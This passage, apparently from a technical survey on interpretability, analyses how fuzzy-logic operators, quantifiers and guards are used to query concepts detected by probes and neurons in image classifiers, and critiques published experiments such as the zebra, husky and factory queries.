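Take 100 photographs to which the probes give 0.8 for "striped" and 0.7 for "horse-like", and suppose the probes are right on average, so that 80 of the photographs really are striped and 70 really are horse-like. At most 70 can be both. At least 50 must be both, because the 30 that are not horse-like can account for no more than 30 of the 80 striped ones. In general, if A has probability *p* and B has probability *q*, then

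$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; \Pr(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is the Łukasiewicz "and", and the upper bound is the Gödel "and". The product, 56 photographs in this example, is correct if the two concepts are independent, meaning that learning that a photograph is striped does not change the chance that it is horse-like. The order is reversed for "or", where Gödel logic gives the lowest possible probability (0.8 here) and Łukasiewicz logic gives the highest (1).

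So a user who reads truth degrees as probabilities makes a claim about the world by choosing a t-norm.

| How the two concepts co-occur | Correct "and" | A plausible pair |
|---|---|---|
| The rarer one occurs only where the commoner one does | Gödel | "zebra" and "horse family" |
| Each is as common with the other as without it | Product | "striped" and "photographed at noon" |
| They overlap as little as their frequencies allow | Łukasiewicz | "black and white" and "colourful" |

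The claim is hard to judge by common sense because it concerns photographs with the same pair of probe values. Even if two concepts are unrelated in general, their probes may both fail on the same blurred photographs. The user also applies one t-norm throughout the formula, although all but the shortest formulas are likely to mix pairs of all three kinds.

Even when concepts are independent, the product operators can give the wrong probability if a concept occurs twice. For example, "(striped and indoors) or (striped and not indoors)" means "striped". If both concepts are independent and have probability 0.5, the correct answer is 0.5. The product operators give 0.44 because they treat the two bracketed parts as independent, although they exclude each other. The Łukasiewicz operators give 0, and Gödel's happen to give 0.5.

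### Are fuzzy operators good enough?

The reasons to use these operators are mostly practical. Schwalbe and colleagues evaluate a rule at every pixel with a few standard array operations, which add almost no computation to running the detector. The operators also let small changes in a probe's output affect the answer, so a computer can use the operators to retrain the network. The baseline in Schwalbe and colleagues' comparison rounds each value at 0.5 first, so "0.8 and 0.7" and "0.51 and 0.51" both evaluate to 1. Because each operator's result depends only on the values it combines, the user can train each probe separately and reuse it in any formula, without collecting data on which concepts occur together.

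Someone who wants probabilities can object that doing without co-occurrence data is a problem, because those data determine the answer. The exact calculation lists every combination of true and false for the concepts, finds the probability of each combination, and adds up those in which the formula is true. Three concepts give only eight combinations, but 30 give over a billion, and someone has to estimate the probability of each. Two compromises take less work. A user can report the two Fréchet bounds instead of a single number, which for the conjunction of five concepts at 0.9 each are 0.5 and 0.9. Or the user can collect pictures of striped, horse-like animals and train one probe on the conjunction, though each new formula then requires new examples.

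The reply is convincing when people will read the result as the probability that a claim is true. It matters less when the query only ranks photographs or picks out suspicious ones for inspection, because a rule can get the order roughly right even if the numbers are wrong. Schwalbe and colleagues describe the benefit of fuzzy logic, which keeps the graded values, as slight in their tests.

### Combining neurons into a boathouse detector

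Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, tested whether fuzzy operators can combine a network's existing concepts into a detector for a new one. They used a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,473 concepts (the 1,000 ImageNet labels and 473 broader categories), they searched the 1,024 neurons in the layer before the output layer for the one that best picked out pictures of the concept, rather than training a probe.

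They measured how well each neuron detected a concept by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen picture with the concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best neuron for "boat" was number 61, for "house" number 899 and for "lakeside" number 575. They rescaled each neuron's activations using their mean and standard deviation over ImageNet pictures, then applied a sigmoid to put all values between 0 and 1.

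They then wrote six formulas by hand to describe scene classes in another collection, Places365. For "boathouse", the formula was "boat and house and lakeside":

$$g(x) = \min\bigl(f_{\text{boat}}(x),\; f_{\text{house}}(x),\; f_{\text{lakeside}}(x)\bigr).$$

The combined detectors achieved a higher AUC for their scene classes than any of the individual neurons in them, even though the formulas were written by intuition and the neurons were chosen on a different set of pictures. But Bykov and colleagues tested only six formulas and did not compare the minimum with a plain average of the same neurons. An average would also draw on three sources of evidence, so the experiment shows that combining the neurons helped, but not that the logical "and" was the reason.

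They chose the Gödel operators after a larger comparison with the product, Łukasiewicz and Yager operators. They tested each family on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct concept for each neuron is known, and drew 1,000 random formulas for each test. The Gödel operators had the highest AUC throughout, and their performance dropped least as the formulas grew longer.

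ImageNet gives each picture a single label, so no picture is both a goldfish and a bus. The test of "and" therefore included no concepts that occur together and used formulas such as "goldfish and not bus". That formula picks out the same pictures as "goldfish", so an operator could do well by leaving the goldfish neuron's ranking unchanged.

The scaling also put the Łukasiewicz operators at a disadvantage. After rescaling, a picture with an average activation gets 0.5 for every label, although only one picture in a thousand has any given label. Two such values add up to 1, so "goldfish or bus" reaches its maximum on pictures of neither, and many pictures tie. The AUC as Bykov and colleagues define it gives no credit for ties. With calibrated probabilities, the result could have been reversed, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive labels add up, as in the Łukasiewicz "or". The comparison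 supports Gödel operators for neurons scaled in this way and for tasks where only the ranking matters.

In another experiment, they used "and" to combine several neurons for the same concept, and sorted pictures into 46 Caltech101 categories that have close equivalents in ImageNet. They assigned each category its best neuron, or the minimum of its best two, five or ten. They chose these neurons without using any Caltech pictures. The last row of the table shows an ordinary linear classifier that they trained on Caltech pictures, using all the neurons of the same layer.

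| Neurons per category | AlexNet | DenseNet161 | EfficientNet B4 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.91% | 62.50% | 39.96% | 47.12% |
| 2 | 42.95% | 70.51% | 69.23% | 60.79% |
| 5 | 40.17% | 75.00% | 80.88% | 78.31% |
| 10 | 30.88% | 69.12% | 86.11% | 79.49% |
| Trained linear classifier | 91.67% | 97.76% | 94.76% | 98.29% |

Guessing gives about 2% accuracy, so even one neuron per category carries a lot of information. Pooling more than doubled EfficientNet's accuracy, but with ten neurons it lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks, by 13 percentage points. Because pooling takes the minimum, one poor neuron can spoil the result, and a network with few good neurons for a concept soon has to include poor ones. The trained classifier beat the best pooled version by between 9 and 49 points, which favors probes over single neurons wherever the user has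 examples to train them on.

### Searching for a formula instead of writing one

In the boathouse experiment, a person wrote the formula. Most work that applies logic to individual neurons instead starts from a neuron and searches for the formula that best describes when the neuron is active. These formulas are called compositional explanations.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) traces the approach to Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. Network Dissection marks the places in a set of images where a neuron's activation is unusually high, commonly the top 0.5%, and compares them with regions that people have labelled with concepts such as "cat", "car" or "white". The score for each concept is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover, as for the concept masks of Schwalbe and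 colleagues. Each neuron is then given the single concept with the highest score. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended this to formulas such as "(cat or car) and white".

These methods don't have to choose a t-norm because they first convert activations and labels to 0 or 1, and all t-norms agree on those values. They must instead choose a cut-off for the conversion, which can also change the answer.

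The main obstacle is the number of possible formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking them all in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The usual shortcut is beam search, which keeps a handful of the best single concepts, extends each by one more concept, keeps the best of those, and repeats. It misses any good formula that begins with a mediocre concept. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm finds the best formula in about the same time as a thorough beam search, by discarding groups of formulas that cannot include it.

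To do so, it must bound the overlap between two concepts before computing it, and it again uses the Fréchet bounds, this time on pixels. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels that carry several labels, and 80 of these fit the formula so far and 70 fit the next concept, then between 50 and 70 fit both. Where concepts overlapped, the algorithm showed that 10–40% of the explanations from earlier beam searches were not the best available for the given list of concepts, maximum length and permitted connectives ("and", "or" and "and not").

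Bykov and colleagues also use beam search to find formulas, but they score them by AUC, so they need only labels for whole pictures. Scoring by AUC and scoring by shared area can lead to quite different descriptions. For one neuron in a scene classifier, the best description was "car" by shared area and "ocean" by AUC, even though "ocean" had a shared area of 0. Some of the pictures that activated the neuron most were of the ocean.

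A single score can also fail to identify one description as the meaning of a neuron. For neuron 88 of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, the search found "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the pictures and has an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required a broader description, the search found "public transport or motor vehicle, and not car", which covers 1.6% and has an AUC of 0.82.

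The search also depends on the list of concepts, since it can only find concepts that are on it. Using a list with no entry for watermarks, it described another ResNet18 neuron as "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the description changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three that contribute most to the label "carton".

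Later work makes the list of concepts easier to change. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a model marks the regions instead of human annotators, and the user can add or remove concepts after seeing the first explanations. This brings the search closer to querying, though any mistakes the model makes in marking regions affect the explanation.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies rules to the features of sparse autoencoders, with text tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs. A rule was found for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. A search that tries many formulas will find some that fit the examples by luck. Users who keep rewording a query until the truth degree looks good run the same risk, which they would avoid by writing one formula in advance,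 so they should check the final wording on new photographs.

The same work examined the tokens that activate two features at once, which is the plain "and" of the two. These tokens were usually the most typical cases of both features. But in 7 of 37 cases, they formed a clear concept of their own even though a language model found nothing in common between the two features. A user who picks two features by their labels and joins them with "and" may therefore not get the conjunction of those labels.

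## Implication and "for all"

Evaluating the query "every zebra is striped" takes one rule to compute "if zebra, then striped" for each photograph and another to combine the results into one truth degree. There are several versions of each rule, and the choice can change the answer from nearly 1 to 0 on the same photographs.

### Two kinds of implication

In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Fuzzy logic extends this to degrees in two standard ways. A strong implication treats the sentence as "not A, or B" and computes it with the rule *S* for "or":

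$$I_S(a, b) = S(1 - a,\; b).$$

A residuated implication starts from how people use a rule. Someone who accepts both "A" and "if A then B" can conclude B, a step that logicians call modus ponens. The rule therefore gets the highest truth degree *z* for which "A and the rule" is no truer than B:

$$I_R(a, b) = \max\{\, z \in [0, 1] : T(a, z) \le b \,\}.$$

When *T* is the product, the condition is *a* · *z* ≤ *b*. If *a* is at most *b*, every *z* meets it, so the result is 1. Otherwise the result is *b*/*a*, the largest *z* that meets it.

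| Logic | Strong implication | Residuated implication |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(1 − *a*, *b*) | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b* |
| Product | 1 − *a* + *a* · *b* | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b*/*a* |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*) | min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*) |

All of these match the classical "if ... then" on the values 0 and 1, but they can differ widely in between. Suppose a photograph of a teapot gets 0.02 for "zebra" and 0.01 for "striped", and a photograph of a vase gets 0.01 for "zebra" and 0.02 for "striped".

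| "If zebra, then striped" | Teapot (0.02, 0.01) | Vase (0.01, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel, strong | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Product, strong | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Łukasiewicz, both kinds | 0.99 | 1 |
| Gödel, residuated | 0.01 | 1 |
| Product, residuated | 0.5 | 1 |

Schwalbe and colleagues warn that the residuated implications of Gödel and product logic are unstable when both values are small. The teapot and the vase differ by 0.01 on each concept, well within a probe's error, and neither photograph has anything to do with zebras. Most photographs in a mixed collection are like these. If half resemble the teapot and half the vase, the average truth degree is 0.75 with the residuated product and 0.985 with the strong one, a difference that reflects only noise in the probes.

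Residuated implications have the advantage of making "if A then A" completely true, while the strong product implication gives it only 0.75 when A is 0.5. They are also easy to interpret, since "if A then B" is 1 exactly when B is at least as true as A. But that comparison makes sense only if the two probes use the same scale, so it depends heavily on calibration.

Strong implications preserve contraposition, the law that "if zebra, then striped" means the same as "if not striped, then not zebra", but the residuated implications of Gödel and product logic do not. If a photograph scores 0.9 for "zebra" and 0.6 for "striped", the residuated implication of product logic gives 0.67 for the original sentence and 0.25 for its contrapositive.

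The two product implications also have different interpretations in terms of probability. The strong one equals 1 − *a*(1 − *b*), which is 1 minus the truth degree of "zebra and not striped". If the concepts are independent, this is the probability that the photograph is not a counterexample. A user who asks whether zebras are striped probably wants the probability of stripes given that the animal is a zebra. The residuated value is the highest possible value of this conditional probability, because it equals the upper Fréchet bound for "zebra and striped" divided by the probability of "zebra".

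Serafini, d'Avila Garcez and their co-authors recommend the strong product implication for Logic Tensor Networks because networks train well with it, and Wagner uses it unless he states otherwise. Its drawback for queries is that any photograph with a low value for "zebra" gets a high value for the whole sentence, whatever the stripe probe returns.

### From one photograph to many

Evaluating the formula on *n* photographs produces *n* truth degrees, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. An aggregator is a function that combines them into a single truth degree. On a finite set, "for all" is equivalent to joining all the cases with "and", so every t-norm provides an aggregator. For example, the user can take the minimum of all the values or their product.

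The minimum and the product are both very strict. The minimum depends only on the photograph with the lowest value. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the example of a raven covered in red paint, which would make "all ravens are black" false. The product shrinks with every photograph whose value is below 1, and on a large set it can become too small for a computer to represent. Van Krieken and colleagues avoid this in training by adding the logarithms of the values, but the sum is never positive, so it can't serve as a truth degree. With *n* photographs, the Łukasiewicz version is above 0 only if the average value exceeds (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 0.9997 when *n* is 3,000.

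The ordinary mean tolerates exceptions, perhaps too easily. Logic Tensor Networks use a generalised mean of the errors, where the error of a photograph is its distance from full truth:

$$A_p = 1 - \left( \frac{e_1^p + e_2^p + \dots + e_n^p}{n} \right)^{1/p}, \qquad \text{with } e_i = 1 - x_i \text{ and } p \ge 1.$$

The exponent *p* sets the strictness. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and at *p* = 2 it gives 1 minus the root-mean-square error. Larger values of *p* give more weight to the worst photographs, and the result approaches the minimum as *p* grows.

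| Aggregator | 100 photographs at 0.9 | 99 photographs at 1, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0 |
| Product | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Error mean, *p* = 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Error mean, *p* = 10 | 0.9 | 0.37 |

If a share *q* of the photographs fail completely and the rest succeed completely, the error mean is 1 − *q*^(1/*p*). A result of 0.9 corresponds to exceptions in 10% of the photographs at *p* = 1, in 1% at *p* = 2 and in 0.1% at *p* = 3, so a satisfaction level means little to a reader who does not know *p*. Serafini, d'Avila Garcez and their co-authors suggest setting *p* separately for each formula, according to how strictly the user means "for all". That is sensible for a single rule, but if two rules have different values of *p*, a user cannot tell from their satisfaction levels which has more exceptions.

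Some rules have two quantifiers. Schwalbe and colleagues, for instance, score a rule over the pixels of each image and then over the images of a test set. If there are two images of 100 pixels each and the rule fails at a single pixel, taking the minimum over pixels and then the mean over images gives 0.5. Taking the mean over pixels and then the minimum over images gives 0.99.

### Vacuous truth

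A sentence of the form "if A then B" is vacuously true wherever A is false. Suppose a collection has 3,000 images, of which 50 show zebras, and the network's "zebra" score is 1 on those and 0 on the rest. The stripe probe is useless and returns 0 for every zebra. "If zebra, then striped" is then 0 on the 50 zebras and 1 on the other 2,950 images, so the mean is 2,950/3,000 = 0.983. The error mean with *p* = 2 is

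$$1 - \sqrt{50/3000} = 0.871.$$

| Stripe probe on the 50 zebras | Mean, all images | Error mean (*p* = 2), all images | Mean, zebras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 0.992 | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| 0 on every zebra | 0.983 | 0.871 | 0 |

With the mean, a perfect probe and a useless one score less than 0.02 apart, and adding irrelevant pictures narrows the gap further. In a collection of 30,000 images with the same 50 zebras, the useless probe scores 0.998 by the mean and 0.959 by the error mean. The scores can still rank two networks on the same images, but a difference between collections may only reflect which has fewer zebras.

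Classical logic avoids this problem because one unstriped zebra makes the sentence false, however many teapots there are. The minimum and the product avoid it too. They come from t-norms, under which joining a completely true statement to others by "and" changes nothing, so the 2,950 irrelevant images don't affect the score. In a mean, each of those images counts as a success. The tolerance that makes a mean attractive for rules with exceptions therefore also lets irrelevant images raise the score.

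A user can measure the effect by rerunning the query with a stripe probe that returns 0 for every image. With the strong product implication and the mean, this gives the lowest score any stripe probe could produce, which is 1 minus the average truth degree of "zebra", or 0.983 in the example. A query result of 0.985 would then be only slightly above this minimum.

### Guarded quantifiers

The direct remedy is to leave the irrelevant images out. Logic Tensor Networks allow a guarded quantifier, which carries a condition, called the guard, and aggregates only over the items that meet it:

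$$\forall x : \text{zebra}(x)\;\; \text{striped}(x).$$

The guarded form reads "for all *x* such that *x* is a zebra, *x* is striped". Serafini, d'Avila Garcez and their co-authors compare it with the implication using three items, of which only the last two meet the guard. The property's truth degrees for the three items are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The implication gives 1, 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.833. The guarded form averages only 0.7 and 0.8, which gives 0.75. Schwalbe and colleagues also recommend the guarded form where it applies, because the implication generally gives large values when only a small subset of items meets the guard.

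A guarded "for all" statement can still be vacuously true if no item meets the guard. In that case, Logic Tensor Networks return 1 for "for all" and 0 for "there exists". "Every zebra is striped" would therefore score 1 on a collection without zebras, so the user should report how many images met the guard.

The guards in Logic Tensor Networks are conditions with a yes-or-no answer, such as "age below 10". Membership in "zebra" is a truth degree, and "striped and horse-like" combines two of them. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez and their co-authors mention the option of a threshold, so that an item counts if its truth degree exceeds a chosen value. The result may then depend on that value. Take four photographs:

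| Photograph | zebra | striped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The guarded mean falls from 0.9 at a threshold of 0.6 to 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.4. Reporting the result at several thresholds would at least show how much it depends on the doubtful cases.

Another option is to weight each photograph by its membership:

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{zebra}(x_i) \cdot \text{striped}(x_i)}{\sum_i \text{zebra}(x_i)}.$$

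This score needs no threshold. It equals the mean of the strong product implication, rescaled so that the lowest possible score becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. However, many tiny memberships can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose the 50 zebras get 1 for "zebra", the other 2,950 images get 0.01 each, and the stripe probe is perfect on the zebras and returns 0 elsewhere. The irrelevant images have a total weight of 29.5, against 50 for the zebras, so the score is 0.63. A threshold of 0.5 would give the correct score of 1.

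The result can also depend on whether the guard comes from human labels or from the network's own "zebra" score. Both are reasonable choices. With human labels, the query tests whether the probe finds stripes on real zebras. With the network's score, the query leaves out every zebra the network missed and includes anything the network mistook for one.

Wagner also restricts queries by adding a condition to the "if" part. For his small network that learned *A* and *B* from points on a plane, the query "if not *A*, then *B*" fails on points that belong to neither. To exclude those points, he proposes "if (*A* or *B*) and not *A*, then *B*". But this sentence is true in classical logic whatever *A* and *B* mean, so a high truth degree is little evidence of what the network has learned. If the network wrongly returned 0 for both predicates on every point of *B*, "*A* or *B*" would be false there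 and the sentence would be vacuously true. Using the points' labels to restrict the query would reveal the mistake, because "if not *A*, then *B*" would score 0 on every point labelled *B*.

### "There exists"

In classical logic, "some *x* is striped" means the same as "it is not the case that every *x* is unstriped". Logicians call the two quantifiers duals. An aggregator for "for all" therefore determines one for "there exists": subtract every truth degree from 1, aggregate, and subtract the result from 1. The minimum becomes the maximum, and the product becomes the probabilistic sum, 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)...(1 − *x*ₙ). The mean, however, turns into itself:

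$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i.$$

If "for all" is an ordinary mean, "everything is striped" and "something is striped" always get the same truth degree. Logic Tensor Networks avoid this by using the error mean with *p* above 1. Its dual, the generalised mean, raises the truth degrees to the power *p*, averages them and takes the *p*-th root. The result approaches the maximum as *p* grows, but at small values of *p* it can still be low when only a few cases are true.

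Suppose a user asks whether any image in a collection of 3,000 shows a striped object. In one collection, the probe for "striped" returns 1 for a single image and 0 for the rest. In another, no image shows stripes, but the probe returns 0.01 for each.

| "There exists" as | One image at 1, the rest at 0 | All 3,000 images at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Generalised mean, *p* = 2 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
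| Probabilistic sum | 1 | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.01 |

Only the maximum gives the right result for both collections. Schwalbe and colleagues prefer a version of "there exists" that comes from a fuzzy logic, such as the maximum, because the mean stays low when too few items have high truth degrees. This matters for a pedestrian detector because an overlooked arm may cover only 1,600 of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 × 480 image. Even if the alarm were 1 at all of those pixels and 0 elsewhere, its mean would be about 0.005.

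Because "there exists" takes the maximum, one faulty pixel is enough to make it true. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest smoothing the pixel values first, so that an isolated peak counts for less. In a query over photographs, the user can look at the picture that produced the maximum and decide whether it is a real example.

Combining a mean for "for all" with a maximum for "there exists" breaks the duality between the two quantifiers. If one zebra in 50 lacks stripes, "not every zebra is striped" gets 0.02 and "some zebra is not striped" gets 1. These sentences mean the same thing in ordinary English, so the user has to decide whether to ask how common exceptions are or whether any exist.

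### The raven paradox

The philosopher Carl Hempel described a puzzle about evidence in 1945. It seems obvious that seeing a black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black, and that evidence for a claim supports every logically equivalent claim. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and a white shoe is an instance of the second claim. So a white shoe should be evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd.

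Van Krieken and colleagues show how the puzzle also arises in fuzzy queries. Suppose one network has classified 1,000 objects as black ravens and one as a non-black raven. Another has classified 1,000 objects as neither black nor ravens, and one as a non-black raven. An implication gives 1 both to a black raven and to an object that is neither black nor a raven, and 0 to a non-black raven. If "for all" is computed as the mean, "all ravens are black" has a truth degree of 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, for both networks, even though the only raven the second network found is not black. If a guard restricts the mean to ravens, the first network still scores 0.999, but the second scores 0.

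Wagner discusses the paradox as a problem of learning: what should a network change when it has classified something as a non-black raven? *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) lists four responses:

- Trust "raven" and correct the colour, which is modus ponens.
- Trust "not black" and withdraw "raven", which logicians call modus tollens.
- Distrust both and conclude that the object is black but not a raven.
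- Accept the object as an exception to the rule.

Van Krieken and colleagues argue that modus tollens is most likely to be right, because the world contains far more non-black objects that are not ravens than ravens. They look for implications that correct the network accordingly. Wagner prefers to supply the missing information as data, by explicitly adding the rule "if it is not black, it is not a raven" and examples of non-ravens in various colours. He concedes that these examples may be hard to collect when the range of possible objects is open-ended.

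He intends this remedy for training, and it does not help with a query. Under a strong implication, a rule and its contrapositive have the same truth degree on every photograph, so the contrapositive adds no information about the photographs already in the collection. Adding pictures of non-ravens raises the mean because the rule is vacuously true of them.

Guards avoid the absurd conclusion by allowing logically equivalent sentences to get different scores. In the earlier example of 3,000 images, the stripe probe fails on all 50 zebras. Suppose it also finds stripes in 500 of the other images. Of the 2,500 images without detected stripes, 2,450 do not show zebras. "Everything unstriped is not a zebra", guarded by "unstriped", therefore scores 0.98, while "every zebra is striped", guarded by "zebra", scores 0, so the user has to choose the guard that matches the question.

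Wagner adds an example of how people misread implications. People are told that if there is an exam tomorrow, Lisa studies late in the library, and then that there is no exam. Many conclude that she is not in the library, which does not follow because she may have other reasons to be there. Wagner suggests that people understand the rule as "if and only if". A user may make the same mistake with "if zebra, then striped", which does not imply that everything else is unstriped. A user who means "if and only if" has to query both directions.

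### "All images in this set" and "all images"

A query's "for all" ranges over a finite list of examples. Van Krieken and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic assumption that reflects how machine learning uses data, and they note that many results of mathematical fuzzy logic do not carry over to this finite setting. In Logic Tensor Networks, a variable stands for a sequence of examples that may contain repeats. Ten copies of one zebra photograph therefore count ten times when "for all" is computed as a mean, but have the same effect as one copy when it is computed as a minimum.

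If the set is too large to evaluate completely, the user can evaluate a random batch. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the calculation is then no longer sound, because different batches can give the same formula different truth degrees. Suppose 999 of 1,000 photographs satisfy a rule completely and one violates it completely. A random batch of 100 misses the exception 90% of the time, and the minimum and the mean are then both 1. If the batch includes the exception, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.99.

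If the set is a random sample of a larger population of photographs, its mean also estimates the mean for that population. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of relevant photographs. If all 50 zebras in a sample of 3,000 photographs have stripes, up to about 6% of zebras in the wider population could lack them, at the 95% confidence level. For the unguarded implication, the same calculation uses all 3,000 photographs and gives a limit of 0.1%, but this is a limit on the share of all photographs that show an unstriped zebra. If the photographs come from a search engine, they probably favour typical zebras, so neither limit would apply to zebras in general.

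One counterexample refutes a claim about all possible images, but no number of favourable photographs proves it. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* conjectures that only symbolic reasoning can reach conclusions beyond what a network can generalise to, but offers no proof. Symbolic reasoning can derive "all zebras are mammals" from "all zebras are horse-like animals" and "all horse-like animals are mammals" without using any pictures. But this works only if the premises have no exceptions. If 98% of zebras are striped and 98% of striped things are fabrics, it doesn't follow that any zebra is a fabric.

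## What a query's answer shows about the network

When the zebra formula gets a truth degree of 0.98, a user may conclude that GoogLeNet labels striped, horse-like animals as zebras, and that it does so because it has detected their stripes. The second conclusion is about the network's mechanism rather than its behaviour, so it needs different evidence. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez need this second conclusion because they present their queries as explanations of how the network decides.

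### The zebra and quagga queries

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez took the pictures for their four probes from Broden, a collection that labels textures as well as objects. Wagner gives the operators in his thesis: the product for "and", the strong product implication, and the generalised mean with *p* = 2 for "for all". With these operators, the error of a picture is

$$\text{horselike}(x) \cdot \text{striped}(x) \cdot (1 - \text{zebra}(x)),$$

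which is large only for a striped, horse-like animal that the classifier does not label as a zebra. A result of 0.98 means that the squared errors average 0.02² = 0.0004, so they add up to 1.2 over the 3,000 ImageNet pictures in the query. A classifier that handled every picture perfectly except for one zebra, which it missed completely, would get about the same result.

How good a score of 0.98 is depends on the number of zebras in the set, which Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do not report. GoogLeNet chooses among 1,000 labels, so a sample of 3,000 pictures spread evenly across them would include about three zebras. A classifier that never used the label "zebra" would still score 0.97 on that sample, because the formula is vacuously true of nearly every other picture. If the set had 300 zebras, the same classifier would score 0.68, and 0.98 would be a strong result.

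The local query used a picture of a quagga, an animal that GoogLeNet has no label for. The probes detected the horse family and stripes, and the classifier's output was "zebra". This shows that the layer's activations distinguish stripes and horse-like animals even in a species without a label. The query cannot identify which concepts led to the output, although Wagner and d'Avila Garcez take it as insight into why the network chose "zebra". On a single picture, any implication between concepts that are all present is true. Suppose that "horse-like", "striped" and "zebra" all get 0.95. Then "if horse-like and striped, then zebra" gets 0.95, but so do "if zebra, then striped" and "if striped, then horse-like". So would "if outdoors, then zebra", given a good probe for "outdoors".

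They also tested whether colour matters, using the rule that a striped, horse-like animal that is not black and white is not a zebra. The rule scored 0.09 before any retraining, and they concluded that the classifier ignores colour. With *p* = 2, a score that low means the rule failed, at least partly, on 83% or more of the pictures. An ordinary mixture of ImageNet pictures could not produce that score, because the rule is vacuously true of teapots and buses. The 0.09 must come from the quagga alone or from a set mostly of striped, horse-like animals that the colour probe did not count as black and white. If the 0.98 comes from a mixed sample, the two scores are not comparable.

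### Huskies in the snow and the factory floor

In his thesis, Wagner also ran queries on a classifier with a known flaw, recreating an experiment that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016 to demonstrate LIME. LIME hides parts of a picture, measures how the output changes, and highlights the parts that affected it most. Wagner trained a simple classifier on the features of Inception, another ImageNet network, using 80 pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow around it. He then trained a snow probe on 25 pictures of landscapes with and without snow, and ran the queries on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of huskies and other dogs. "If wolf, then snow" scored high, and the queries also indicated that the classifier did not label pictures with snow as dogs.

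Wagner argues that a query's answer is easier to understand than LIME's output, because the user of LIME sees a highlighted background and has to work out that the snow matters. A query also covers a set of pictures. He concedes that the user has to suspect snow before asking about it, and suggests using LIME to find questions worth asking. His comparison leaves out that LIME experiments on the classifier by hiding the snow and measuring the fall in the "wolf" score, while a query only shows that snow and the label "wolf" occur together.

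The husky query is still fairly convincing because its test pictures include huskies in snow. Wolves and snow always occurred together in the training set, so a classifier that recognised wolves by their faces would have satisfied the same formulas there as one that relied on snow. Pictures of huskies in snow can distinguish the two. The zebra query had no comparable pictures apart from the quagga.

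Wagner also applied the method to an example from Doran and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that a truly explainable system should provide its own line of reasoning instead of leaving users to make one up. In their example, a system recognises a factory from the machines, boxes and concrete floor in a picture. Wagner trained probes for these three concepts and for "factory" on CLIP's image encoder, using 100 positive and 100 negative pictures for each. He then evaluated four formulas on 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

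| Formula | Truth degree |
|---|---|
| If machines, concrete and boxes, then factory | 0.97 |
| If factory, then machines | 0.92 |
| If factory, then concrete | 0.86 |
| If factory, then boxes | 0.46 |

He infers that boxes matter least to the model. When he replaced the probes with text descriptions of the concepts, the top formula again scored 0.97, and "if neither concrete nor machines, then not a factory" scored 0.74.

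In the version with probes, "factory" is also a probe. All four probes compute their outputs from the same list of numbers, and none receives another's result, so deleting the machine probe would not change the truth degree of "factory" for any picture. The 0.97 therefore reflects which probe outputs tend to be high together, not a step from machines to factories. Wagner concludes that his method meets the standard of Doran and colleagues. The answer has the form they asked for, but it doesn't show that CLIP reasons in this way, because the user wrote the line of reasoning and the query measured how well it fits.

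The zebra query has the same structure when the probes use GoogLeNet's last layer before the classifier. The stripe probe and the "zebra" output are then both calculated from the same 1,024 numbers.

### Truth degrees and TCAV scores

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors or TCAV, measures how an output responds to a change. Let *v* be the concept vector for stripes, scaled to length 1, and let *h* be the function that computes the "zebra" score from the activations at layer *l*. The sensitivity of the score to stripes on a picture *x* is the directional derivative

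$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S*(*x*) is above 0. It ignores the size of the derivative, although Kim and colleagues note that another version could account for it.

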